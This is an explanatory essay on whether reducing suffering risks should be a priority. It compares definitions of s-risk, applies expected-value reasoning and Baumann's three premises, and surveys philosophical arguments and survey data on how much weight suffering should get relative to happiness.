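# How to decide whether reducing suffering risks should be a priority

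## What is being decided, and what the answer depends on

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of a future containing vastly more suffering than there has been on Earth so far. The usual examples involve technologies nobody has built yet. A spacefaring civilisation might force enormous numbers of digital minds (computer systems that have experiences, if such things are possible) to work, or carry wild animals, with their predators and diseases, to other planets. A dictator with advanced technology might keep a population in misery indefinitely. Most of the writing on s-risks dates from the mid-2010s or later and comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

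Almost everyone agrees that reducing suffering risks would be good. It is much harder to decide whether this work should take priority, because time spent on it can't be spent on other problems. The main alternative is preventing human extinction. The two aims overlap, but some work helps with one and does little for the other. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), the written version of a talk to effective altruists, gives two examples. Disaster shelters might keep humanity from dying out, but to a first approximation they don't change how the future goes if humanity survives. A mechanism that reliably shut down a superintelligent AI after 1,000 years would hardly lower the risk of extinction, but it would end any suffering the AI was causing.

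### Four definitions

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote in 2016 of risks of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", and DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* keeps their wording. In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) defines "significant" as Gloor does, relative to expected future suffering. This is the suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability, all added up. Daniel mentions this relative standard at the top of his text and then proposes an absolute one, severe suffering on a cosmic scale that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. The absolute standard is easier to apply, and "s-risk" has that meaning here unless another is named. People who talk about s-risks often use the term more loosely to mean outcomes worse than human extinction, according to *S-risks*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

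These four mean different things, although they sound alike. One hypothetical future shows the difference. Its population is so large that the unhappiest 1% together endure 10,000 times as much suffering as Earth has seen in its whole history, while the other 99% are happy.

This future is clearly an s-risk by Daniel's definition. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, confirms that writers on the subject generally count mixed outcomes as s-risks if the suffering in them is vast and severe.

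By the relative standard, the answer depends on what else might happen. If the mixed future has a probability of 1% and every other possible future is nearly free of suffering, expected future suffering is about 100 Earth-histories' worth (1% of 10,000), and the mixed future contains a hundred times that. If there is also a 1% chance of a different future with 100 million Earth-histories of suffering, expected future suffering rises to about a million, and 10,000 is only 1% of that. The mixed future contains the same amount of suffering in both cases, but it is an obvious s-risk in the first and a doubtful one in the second, and the phrase "cosmically significant" is too vague to rule out either classification.

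If "s-risk" means a future worse than extinction, then which futures count depends on one's values. Suppose a future has 99 happy lives for every miserable one, a happy life holds as much happiness as a miserable life holds suffering, and an empty future has a value of zero. Someone who values adding happy lives would call this future worse than extinction only if they thought it takes more than 99 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, while someone who sees no value in adding happy lives would call it worse at any exchange rate.

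The choice of definition therefore changes what someone working on s-risks would do. Under Daniel's definition, they would try to spare the 1% and leave the 99% as they are, and people with nearly any moral view would welcome that. Someone who works on outcomes worse than extinction, and who weighs happiness and suffering equally, would ignore this future and focus on hellish ones. The definition also changes how likely s-risks are. 80,000 Hours thinks it very likely that the future will hold some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. Combining the likelihood under the broad definition with the severity under the narrow one produces a case for priority that neither definition supports.

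The older and better-known term "existential risk" causes similar confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as a risk that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction risk is therefore one kind of existential risk. Daniel introduced s-risks as another kind, but his text, as revised in 2019, allows for an exception. Some people might regard a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness as humanity's potential fulfilled, so for them it would be an s-risk but not an existential risk. Baumann notes that people who see worth only in a cosmic future without severe suffering will count every s-risk as existential. For setting priorities, it is more useful to compare s-risks with extinction risk, because a budget for "existential risk" may or may not include work on s-risks.

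Rozas (2023) makes the sharpest criticism of the absolute definition in *Review of the book*, which discusses Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). He objects that nobody can say where the threshold lies. A sore finger tomorrow falls below it and suffering throughout the galaxy falls above it, but the rise of industrial animal farming also falls below it, which he finds too restrictive. Baumann (2018) accepts this consequence in a footnote to *A typology of s-risks*, which requires suffering to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand or more). The slaughter of about 70 billion land animals a year, DiGiovanni's figure for 2020, does not qualify. I think this is a problem for the label more than for the decision, because two uses of money differ in how much suffering they prevent wherever anyone draws the line.

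His other objection is to defining s-risks by total suffering. If humanity filled the universe with people whose lives were wonderful except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort, those minutes could add up to enough suffering for this splendid future to count as a grave s-risk. The example is a good objection to a definition based only on the total, but a weaker one to the wording that Knutsson quotes from Baumann's book, which, like Daniel's, requires severe suffering. Rozas considers using average well-being instead, or the number of lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but admits that these measures also have unpalatable implications. He prefers to define s-risks as possible futures that may bring about substantial amounts of suffering. That would include factory farming and other risks far more likely than a galactic catastrophe, but it drops the requirement of enormous scale,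 on which the argument for prioritizing s-risks mostly relies.

Baumann sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of agents pursuing other goals, as the misery of farmed animals is a by-product of the demand for cheap meat. Agential s-risks come from agents who intend harm, out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to force an opponent to yield. Natural s-risks arise without any powerful agent, for instance if wild animals suffer on a great many planets.

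### Why being the worst is not enough

Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks, and he meant this in terms of scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. The life of a hen in a battery cage is, he suggested, bad enough that it would be better not to bring the hen into existence. An s-risk combines severity of that order with cosmic scope. A quick argument for priority seems to follow, and Daniel set it out in order to reject it:

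1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. Therefore the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

He did not claim that anyone had made this argument. Its first premise is flawed because it leaves out a risk's probability, tractability (how much of the problem a given increase in effort would remove) and neglectedness (how few resources the problem receives now and is expected to receive in the future). If s-risks had zero probability, or if nobody could do anything about them, working on them would be pointless however terrible they were.

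Expected value is the standard way to put such considerations together. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so that a 10% chance of losing 1,000 units is as bad as a 1% chance of losing 10,000. Here are two invented problems, with harm in arbitrary units:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
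| Probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 100 |
| Share of the risk that one more year of work removes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected harm prevented by that year | 0.01 | 1 |

A year spent on B does a hundred times as much good, although A is a thousand times worse. If the probability of A were 1 in 100, a year on A would prevent 10 units, ten times as much as a year on B. Neglectedness affects the row on the share removed, because in a crowded field other people have probably already taken the most effective steps, so an extra year achieves less. The same arithmetic shows that extinction does not have to come first just because it is irreversible.

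One can also read the opening premise as a basic moral principle that the worst outcomes deserve special priority, whatever one expects to happen. Daniel granted that people who hold such a principle have additional reasons to focus on s-risks. Their case for doing so still depends on the risks being possible and preventable.

Not everyone accepts expected value as the rule for choosing. Rozas raises the problem of fanaticism: if an outcome is bad enough, the rule makes preventing it the top priority at any probability above zero. He says most people find this very hard to accept, but he knows of no good alternative that avoids it. How much the objection matters here depends on how likely s-risks are. Rozas reports that Baumann puts their probability at no less than 1 in 1,000, and people buy insurance against less likely things. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, the introduction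 to a series on choosing between causes, treats uncertainty about which decision rule to use as separate from uncertainty about facts and values.

Knutsson starts from the ethics of risk rather than from expected value. He asks whether the people exposed to a risk consent to it, whether they are the ones who would benefit, and whether the benefit relieves anything bad. A driver may be justified in putting pedestrians at slightly higher risk to get a badly injured passenger to hospital, but not to intensify someone's pleasure. For the far future, he concludes that measures against extinction should generally also reduce, or at least not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. On his approach, s-risks limit how people may pursue other goals, whatever share of the budget goes to preventing s-risks. His conclusion depends on a moral claim that many would dispute, that creating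 new happy lives is a "pure benefit" that cannot easily justify exposing others to extreme suffering.

### Baumann's three premises

A better argument than the one Daniel rejected has to say where the priority comes from. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, builds it from three premises:

- **Longtermism:** effects on the far future matter most in judging what we do now.
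- **Suffering focus:** avoiding severe suffering or other large-scale harm takes priority over goals such as a flourishing future.
- **Worst-case focus:** guarding against the very bad outcomes lowers expected long-term suffering more than any other approach would.

The main argument for longtermism is based on the claims that a person's date of birth is no good reason to care less about their well-being, and that far more individuals will probably live in the future than are alive today. If humanity stays at 8 billion people, each living for 80 years, for another million years, there will be 12,500 successive populations, or 100 trillion people, not counting animals or digital minds. If their interests count equally and present actions can help them, effects on them far outweigh effects on everyone now alive.

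Baumann points out that the argument still holds if future well-being is discounted somewhat, as long as the rate is low enough. Even at 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a life today, so most of the 100 trillion lives add almost nothing to the total.

The more serious objection concerns the phrase "present actions can help them". DiGiovanni splits longtermism into the claim that future beings are morally important and the claim that it is feasible to have a predictably good influence on them. A person can accept the first claim and still doubt the second, either because later generations may undo whatever we achieve or because of cluelessness, the inability to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. The usual reply is to look for persistent states, which are conditions that last for a very long time once the world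 enters them. If one such state is much more prone to s-risks than another, and people alive now can affect which of them comes about, they need to foresee only the events leading up to it.

Whether to focus on reducing suffering depends on a moral question, how much weight to give suffering relative to happiness, and an empirical one, how effectively people can reduce suffering compared with achieving other goods. A stronger case on one can make up for a weaker case on the other. Someone who expects little suffering in the future would need a strongly suffering-focused view to make reducing it the priority, whereas someone who expects a large-scale moral catastrophe could reach the same priority from quite ordinary values. Baumann prefers to ask what extra effort can change, because asking the more common question of how much happiness and suffering the future will contain tends to lead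 people to treat extinction as the default thing to work on. His preference is reasonable, since a future could contain far more happiness than suffering and still be easier to improve by reducing the suffering.

The case for focusing on worst-case outcomes depends on how suffering is spread across possible futures. Baumann compares a future free of severe suffering, a future with about as much as today, and a future in which an s-risk has come about. If the s-risk would add vastly more suffering than eliminating today's level would remove, guarding against it can do more good even if it is much less likely.

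Each premise rules out a different alternative priority. Without longtermism, helping people and animals alive today takes priority. Someone who accepts longtermism but rejects the suffering focus will probably turn to preventing extinction or securing a very good future. Someone who accepts both but rejects the worst-case focus has reason to work on permanently ending familiar kinds of suffering, such as that of wild animals. Baumann endorses only moderate versions of all three premises. He finds the case for giving s-risks some priority convincing, but he does not think that work on them is orders of magnitude more valuable than other work.

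### Priority over what, for whom, and how much

"Should s-risks be a priority?" is too loose a question to answer without saying what they would take priority over. Baumann lists several long-term alternatives: human survival, a long period of moral reflection, a higher chance of utopia, and improvements that many moral views would endorse as a compromise. DiGiovanni adds preventing stable totalitarianism and improving global cooperation. Most of the argument depends on the comparison with survival, but that may not be the right comparison for everybody. For example, a researcher whose other job offer is in animal welfare should compare s-risk work with animal welfare.

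Some projects make the choice less pressing. Baumann mentions improving political systems and keeping malevolent people out of power, which look good across many scenarios and moral views. A donor to such a project may never have to decide whether it counts as s-risk work.

The answer also depends on who is choosing. In *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, the transcript of his talk, Daniel asked whether reducing s-risks could be the best use of time or money for at least some of his listeners, and closed by saying he had not settled for whom. For an individual, the answer depends partly on skills. Baumann thinks relatively few people can do productive work on s-risks, since much of it is abstract research across several disciplines. Those who can may therefore have a comparative advantage there, even if the cause is not the best one for most people. A funder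 has to ask what the next grant would achieve and whether anyone competent is available to receive it. A movement has to divide many people and grants among causes. Daniel expected effective altruists to keep working on different priorities, partly because their basic values differ and partly because the facts are so hard to establish.

The sensible question for a movement is therefore what share of its resources should go to s-risks. If ten of its 1,000 researchers work on s-risks, moving another 20 might be an excellent idea, but moving another 900 would be a poor one, because the best opportunities are taken first and the researchers' current work also has value. Baumann likewise treats the priority of s-risks as a matter of degree, which depends on how far one accepts each premise. 80,000 Hours takes a middle position. It rates work on s-risks as "sometimes recommended" because it thinks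 this work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than on its top problems.

An individual or a funder is deciding whether the next year of work or sum of money would do more good if it went to reducing s-risks or to the best available alternative. A movement is deciding how much of its total effort to shift to s-risks before further effort would do more good elsewhere.

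### Facts, values and mixtures of the two

The answer to either question depends on the following inputs.

| Input | What one has to judge | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on suffering | How many units of happiness make up for one unit of suffering | Value |
| Adding happy lives | Whether creating them is good, and how good | Value |
| Far future | Whether future beings count equally, and whether we can help them | Mixed |
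| Value of preventing extinction | What a surviving humanity would do, and how good or bad that would be | Mixed |
| Likelihood of s-risks | How probable such futures are | Empirical, under a definition by scale |
| Size of s-risks | How many beings would suffer, how intensely, and whose suffering counts | Mixed |
| Worst-case focus | How much expected suffering lies in the worst futures, and how to treat small probabilities | Mixed |
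| Tractability | How much of the risk additional effort would remove | Empirical |
| Neglectedness | Who works on the problem now, and who will later | Empirical |
| Moral uncertainty and disagreement | How to act when unsure which ethical view is correct, or when others hold a different one | Value |

A question is "empirical" here if its answer depends on how the world is and will be, so two people with opposite values should in principle be able to agree on it. No one has observed an s-risk, and estimates of likelihood and tractability rest on historical parallels, models and personal judgement rather than measurement.

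The mixed inputs need the most care, because a disagreement about values can be mistaken for one about forecasts. Two people who disagree about the size of an s-risk involving digital minds may differ over how many such minds a future civilisation would run, or over whether computer systems can suffer at all, which is a contested question in the philosophy of mind. Or they may agree on both points and differ over how much weight the suffering of such minds deserves. Better forecasts could narrow the dispute about numbers but not the one about moral weight.

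## Setting the weight of suffering against happiness

Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether reducing s-risks should come first, because they weigh suffering differently against happiness. A future with 99 happy lives for every miserable one is clearly good if ten units of happiness make up for one of suffering, but slightly worse than nothing if it takes 100. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for a miserable life will think a future is bad even with a trillion happy lives for each miserable one.

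The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) for friends in effective altruism who gave suffering priority. In it he sorts the options, arguing for the one in the first row of this table and against all the others.

| View | What makes up for suffering | Ord's name |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | The same amount of happiness | Classical utilitarianism |
| Higher finite weight | A larger amount of happiness | Weak negative utilitarianism |
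| Threshold | Enough happiness for milder suffering, nothing for the worst | Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism |
| Full priority | Nothing, but happiness breaks ties | Lexical negative utilitarianism |
| Only suffering counts | Nothing, and happiness has no value of its own | Absolute negative utilitarianism |

"Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. All five views are utilitarian, which means the right act is the one with the best outcome. People who reject utilitarianism also need to decide how much weight to give suffering against happiness, because even someone who believes in rights and duties has to compare outcomes when no right is at stake.

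### What "10 to 1" means

Happiness and suffering have no natural unit, so it isn't obvious what it means to give suffering ten times the weight of happiness. Ord can think of only two ways to put them on one scale. The scale could measure moral value, or it could measure how much an experience adds to or takes away from a person's own well-being. If it measures moral value, a unit of happiness and a unit of suffering matter equally by definition, so every weight is 1. For any other weight to be possible, the scale therefore has to measure well-being.

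Suppose six hours of joy would exactly make up for one hour of a certain pain in Anna's own life, leaving her neither better nor worse off. On that scale, the six hours of joy and the hour of pain are equally large. Someone who gives suffering a weight of 1 thinks six hours of joy also make up for the pain morally, while someone who gives it a weight of 10 thinks it takes 60 hours.

A common way to find the weight a person gives suffering is to ask how much joy would make up for a period of torture, but the answer also depends on how intense they think torture is. Suppose someone says it would take 1,000 days of joy, or 16,000 waking hours, to make up for an hour of torture. If they think an hour of torture lowers well-being 16,000 times as much as an hour of joy raises it, their weight is 1. If they think it lowers well-being only 160 times as much, their weight is 100. The same answer could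 therefore come from a classical utilitarian who thinks torture is extremely intense or a strongly suffering-focused person who thinks it is less so.

Ord thinks the lack of a common unit for suffering and happiness makes a higher finite weight on suffering look incoherent. Knutsson (2016) replies to Ord that this is just as much of a problem for classical utilitarianism. He is right, since weighing the two equally requires a common scale as much as giving suffering ten times the weight does. In a short video on Ord's argument, Benthamite proposes defining one unit of happiness as the experience of the happiest brain that can be built from a fixed number of particles, and one unit of suffering as the experience of the most miserable brain that can be built from the same number. This makes the ratio well defined, but it doesn't show that the two experiences are equally large. If matter can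 produce agony more easily than bliss, the unit of suffering could be larger than the unit of happiness.

Using people's own trade-offs to set the weight also has a weakness. Someone being tortured would probably give up any amount of later joy to make it stop, but a year earlier the same person might have accepted the torture in exchange for later joy. People disagree about which judgement should set the weight, and for extreme suffering the choice can change the result enormously.

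### Equal weight

Classical utilitarians add up everyone's happiness, subtract everyone's suffering and prefer the outcome with the largest total. The best argument for doing so is that people accept some suffering in exchange for happiness in their own lives and seem to gain by it. Ord imagines that everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, each person's trade comes to 10 minus 15, or −5, so it would be right to stop everyone from making a trade that benefits them all.

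Ord's everyday examples include going to the gym and sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Knutsson doubts that these involve suffering. A healthy person on a treadmill may never fall below a neutral state, and exercise prevents worse health later, so even someone who cares only about suffering can recommend it. This is a problem for the examples but not for the argument, because Ord can stipulate that the suffering is real and has no other effects. A better defence is to give suffering the higher weight only when one person suffers for another's happiness. Karl Popper, whose remarks in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* started the modern debate, thought that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, "especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure".

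Giving suffering and happiness equal weight is hardest to defend when some people's extreme suffering benefits others who are already happy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique* of Ord's essay observes that, for a classical utilitarian, creating any amount of extreme suffering would be a net benefit if it made enough very happy people even happier. For example, if torturing one person lowers their well-being by a million units and gives two million contented people one extra unit each, total well-being rises by a million units.

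Ord has two answers to cases like this. He distrusts intuitions about large numbers, since the suffering of a million people and that of a billion feel much the same. He also thinks a utopia built on forced suffering horrifies us partly because of how its builders treat their victims. That part of the horror would remain even if the utopia contained less suffering overall than the alternative, so it can't be evidence for giving suffering a higher weight. The second answer is stronger, but it doesn't help when the suffering has natural causes and someone must choose between relieving it and entertaining the two million.

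Someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight can still focus on reducing suffering. Ord finds it perfectly reasonable to believe that relieving suffering is often more effective than promoting happiness, and expects almost all classical utilitarians to agree.

### A higher finite weight

One view is that enough happiness can always make up for suffering, but that it takes more than an equal amount. Popper gave the usual reason, which is that someone who suffers makes a direct appeal for help, while someone who is doing well makes no similar appeal to be made happier. Knutsson reports that the philosopher James Griffin thought the majority agreed with Popper on this point. The Center for Reducing Suffering says the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld defends such a view.

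Ord thinks Popper's contrast combines two differences. The person who suffers is worse off than the other person, and the help removes something bad instead of adding something good. To separate these differences, he imagines a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving a little happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If people would rather help the wretched person, they care at least partly about helping whoever is worst off, whether the help reduces suffering or adds happiness. This distinction matters less for s-risks, because the victims would be both suffering and among the worst-off beings in existence.

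The weight can differ between kinds of suffering. Vinding holds in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* that imposing extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse than imposing something very unpleasant for the sake of something very pleasant. A person could consistently use a weight of 2 for toothache and 1,000 for torture. The weight for torture matters more for decisions about s-risks, and people also find it harder to judge.

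Any finite weight above 1 is open to Ord's objection about trades that benefit everyone. It also doesn't fully answer the objection to equal weight, because a large enough audience can still outweigh the suffering in the torture case. A weight of 10 raises the number of people who have to gain one unit each from just over one million to just over ten million, and a weight of 1,000 raises it to just over a billion. Someone who thinks no audience is large enough to justify the torture has to reject finite weights.

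### Thresholds that no happiness can make up for

In *Value Lexicality*, Knutsson (2016) separates three claims of this kind. Some philosophers have held that a little of one good, such as virtue, is better than any amount of another, such as pleasure. Others think that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort. The third claim, that goods can't counterbalance some bads at all, matters most here, and Knutsson finds it plausible.

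Supporters then have to say where the threshold lies. One proposal puts it at unbearable suffering, meaning suffering so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. A single instance would then be worse than any amount of bearable suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* traces this proposal to the essayist Brian Tomasik and to Vinding's book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020).

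The intuitive case for a threshold often starts from stories about one victim. In Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar, and a few citizens leave when they find out. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that the story supports a threshold. He thinks readers admire those who leave because they refuse to be complicit in a wrong, even though leaving does nothing for the child. When he imagines the child in a distant country, with no link to the city except that rescuing her would destroy its happiness, he no longer judges that the city must be sacrificed. Mayerfeld, who discusses an older version of the story by William James, says his intuition stays the same under this kind of change. Since the two philosophers disagree about the case once complicity is removed, it can't decide the matter.

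Mogensen has a more rigorous argument, although he doesn't himself endorse its conclusion. It has two main premises:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives one adds to the world, the change is for the worse if enough lives that are not worth living come with them. This holds even if those lives are only just not worth living.

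Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad lives, which contradicts the first premise. The same reasoning works for any number in place of a million, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, good lives can't make up for a large enough number of slightly bad ones. Since a single tortured life is worse still, good lives can't make up for that either.

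The argument also assumes that any two populations can be compared, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. Mogensen shows that dropping the first assumption achieves little, and he finds the other two very hard to give up. The remaining option is to reject one of the premises. Someone who rejects the first premise will probably have to say that enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of unbroken agony. Someone who rejects the second premise has to say that some lives are so good that adding them justifies any number of slightly bad ones. One way to support that view is to score each life separately on deep matters, such as autonomy and meaning, and on trivial ones, and to compare the deep scores first. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a related theory, on which a larger sum of well-being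 is always better, but no number of mediocre lives adds up to as much well-being as a sufficient number of excellent ones.

Mogensen thinks the worst implication of accepting a threshold is that human extinction seems desirable, since it is nearly certain that at least one future person will have a tortured life. Setting the threshold at ten billion tortured lives instead of one hardly helps. He cites an estimate of 10<sup>28</sup> future people, in which case the expected number of tortured lives stays below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life is less than one in a billion billion. Defenders can set the threshold at suffering so deep that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. They can also point out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine what people may do, and that there may be reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the ranking.

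A second difficulty arises under uncertainty. Driving friends to a concert carries a tiny risk of a crash in which someone burns in unbearable pain. If no happiness can justify any risk of that, the drive is wrong, and so is nearly everything else people do for fun. If risks below some cut-off don't count, each of a hundred million drives can be acceptable even though together they will almost certainly cause such a death or injury. Mogensen mentions this family of objections, which Michael Huemer raised in 2010, and several attempts to answer it. The problem is serious for anyone choosing between projects on s-risks, since all these projects only change probabilities.

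### The sequence argument

The most common objection to thresholds uses a chain of small steps. Suppose one person suffers torture at an intensity of 100. It seems worse if ten people suffer at 90, because the pain is nearly as bad and there are ten times as many victims. A hundred people suffering at 81 seems worse still. After 44 such steps, the intensity has fallen below 1, a faint ache, and the number of people has risen to 10<sup>44</sup>. If each group's suffering is worse than that of the group before it, the faint aches together are worse than the torture. But some amount of happiness surely makes up for one faint ache, so 10<sup>44</sup> times as much should make up for them all, and therefore for the torture too.

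Vinding (2022) describes a version within one life, in which each milder pain lasts longer. Ord's version makes each step barely detectable. Ord concludes that anyone who believes in a threshold must accept an infinite jump between two almost identical intensities, between some number of pinpricks and that number plus one, or in the value that extra happiness can add. He finds all three very unintuitive but can imagine someone accepting one of them. He considers them less damaging than his objections to giving absolute priority to even the mildest suffering.

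Knutsson replies that the boundary may be vague. Some people are bald and others are not, yet no single hair makes the difference. Vagueness explains why nobody can point to the step where the chain breaks. It is less helpful to someone who has to choose between two adjacent groups, because they will prefer one or the other, and their choices will have to change somewhere along the chain.

He also suggests that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If all happiness combined could never be worth more than a million units, it could make up for suffering of 500,000 units but never for suffering of 2 million. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counters that a chain of comparisons between pains alone shows that torture is no worse than a large enough number of headaches. Anyone who accepts this and keeps the ceiling must conclude that no amount of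 happiness could make up for enough headaches either, so the threshold no longer sets extreme suffering apart.

A different approach is to cap the total badness of pains at each intensity. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, claims that lexical views can avoid sudden jumps between neighbouring pains, and a small model shows how. Suppose each additional case of a given pain adds less badness than the last, so that the total approaches but never reaches twice the badness of one case. Enough people suffering at 90 can then add up to nearly 180, which is worse than one person at 100. Seven steps down the chain, the intensity is about 48, and no number of people at that level can add up to 100. The torture is therefore worse than any number of those milder pains, even though at each step enough cases of the milder pain are worse than one case of the more intense pain.

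In this model, the total badness of torture also has a ceiling, 200, so past some point additional torture victims hardly matter. This is a serious drawback for anyone worried about s-risks, which are important because of their scale. Removing the ceiling only for the worst pains brings back the jump.

The proposal about consent accepts a break and justifies it on the grounds that unbearable suffering differs in kind from bearable suffering. If it does, a break at that point is less arbitrary than one between 81 and 73. How convincing this is depends on whether people lose the ability to consent at a definite point or gradually, and on whether the suffering of a billion people just short of that point could matter less than the suffering of one person just past it.

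### Only suffering counts

Absolute negative utilitarians believe happiness matters only insofar as it prevents suffering. The best argument for this view comes from the Buddhist and Epicurean idea that a state free of all suffering and craving lacks nothing. People who have never known intense joy, and aren't troubled by its absence, don't appear to be victims of anything.

Ord's objection starts from a utopia with no suffering, full of love and excitement. Something threatens to reduce its inhabitants' pleasures to muzak and potatoes, again without any suffering. An absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent this. Letting happiness break ties would solve that problem, but someone who gives all suffering lexical priority would still have to sacrifice the whole utopia to keep one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a rose thorn.

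The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that words such as "threat" and "reduced" suggest loss and disappointment, which the example is supposed to exclude. To remove this bias, it imagines starting from an empty world and creating either the blissful population or an untroubled one, and it sees nothing clearly wrong with choosing the untroubled one. This reframing weakens the intuition, but many people will still prefer to create the blissful population. The reframing also changes the question to whether to create new lives, and people who value the happiness of existing individuals already disagree about that.

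The oldest objection dates from 1958, when R. N. Smart argued that someone who only wants to minimize suffering should destroy the world if they can do so quickly. Ord adds that saving lives would usually be bad on this view, since every life saved brings more suffering. Knutsson argues that classical utilitarians face a similar problem, because they would seem to have to kill everyone alive if they could replace them with happier people. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, agrees that many of the common objections to it have such counterparts. These violent implications are therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two theories. But Knutsson's comparison doesn't answer Ord's point about negative utilitarianism giving happiness no value.

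Ord also wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson names several who endorsed it or a similar view, including Thomas Metzinger and Clark Wolf.

### What people answer when asked

In an early pilot study with 14 participants, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman described a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Nobody would press it. When asked how long the pleasure would have to last, participants gave answers of 800 minutes or more. In a second version, the pleasure went to several people for a minute each, and all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

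In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues report the pilot but point out that it concerned what people would be willing to do, while they wanted to know which states of the world people consider good. In their first experiment, they asked 474 Americans, recruited online, to imagine a world of 1,000 people who were either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. Some participants stated what percentage of people would have to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its nonexistence. Others answered the same question about the share of time each person spent happy. A second experiment, with 356 participants, varied the intensity of the happiness and unhappiness on a scale from −100 to +100. A third, with 278, described mild happiness and mild unhappiness as exactly equal in intensity, and excluded the few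 participants who didn't accept that an hour of each would cancel out for the people experiencing them.

| What participants compared | Average share that must be happy | Happy per unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture, across people | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| Falling in love and torture, within a life | 75.0% | 3.0 |
| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
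| Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| Mild and equally intense, across people | 61.8% | 1.6 |
| Mild and equally intense, within a life | 60.4% | 1.5 |

All the averages are above 50%, so people tend to want more happiness than suffering. The third experiment is the best evidence that this partly reflects a moral weight, because it was designed to rule out the explanation that people picture suffering as more intense, but the effect was also weakest there. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, as a classical utilitarian would. Participants also made no clear distinction between suffering spread across people and suffering within one life, so the results don't support Popper's idea that the problem lies especially in one person suffering for another's pleasure.

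The last column can't be read as a set of weights. If half the participants answer 51% and the other half 99%, the average is 75%, which implies a weight of 3, although nobody holds a weight near 3. A more basic problem is that no constant weight fits the answers in the second experiment, because participants reacted to intensity, but much too weakly. On the experiment's scale, mild experiences were around 1 and extreme ones around 100. Someone who counted happiness and suffering equally would need only about 1% of people to be extremely happy to make up for mild suffering in the rest, but the average answer was 62%, which corresponds to a weight of about 160. For mild happiness against extreme suffering, the average answer corresponds to a weight of about 0.05, as if suffering mattered far less than happiness. Participants may largely have been comparing the number of happy people with the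 number of suffering people.

In another experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 157 participants judged that adding one extremely happy person to a neutral world was about as good as adding one extremely unhappy person was bad. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, doubted that philosophers should move towards the public's view, because answers like these don't seem to form a consistent one.

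Such surveys can show that giving suffering somewhat more weight is a common attitude, and how much answers depend on wording. People who want to cooperate can also use them to learn what others value. But the surveys can't establish which weight is correct, and they provide little evidence about torture on an astronomical scale. The participants were Americans paid 35 cents to answer a question about 1,000 imaginary people, and most had presumably never experienced anything close to −100.

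### From a weight to a judgement about the future

Whether a future is good on balance depends on how much happiness and suffering it contains and on how much weight suffering gets. Althaus's *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* calls the weight the N-ratio, or normative ratio, which is how many units of good things, such as happiness, a person thinks are needed to outweigh one unit of bad things, such as suffering. The E-ratio is the ratio of bad things to good things that the person expects. If both ratios use the same units, the future is good on balance when the N-ratio multiplied by the E-ratio is less than 1. For example, a person who expects one unit of suffering for every 20 of happiness has an E-ratio of 0.05. The future is then good at an N-ratio of 10, which gives a product of 0.5, and bad at an N-ratio of 50, which gives a product of 2.5.

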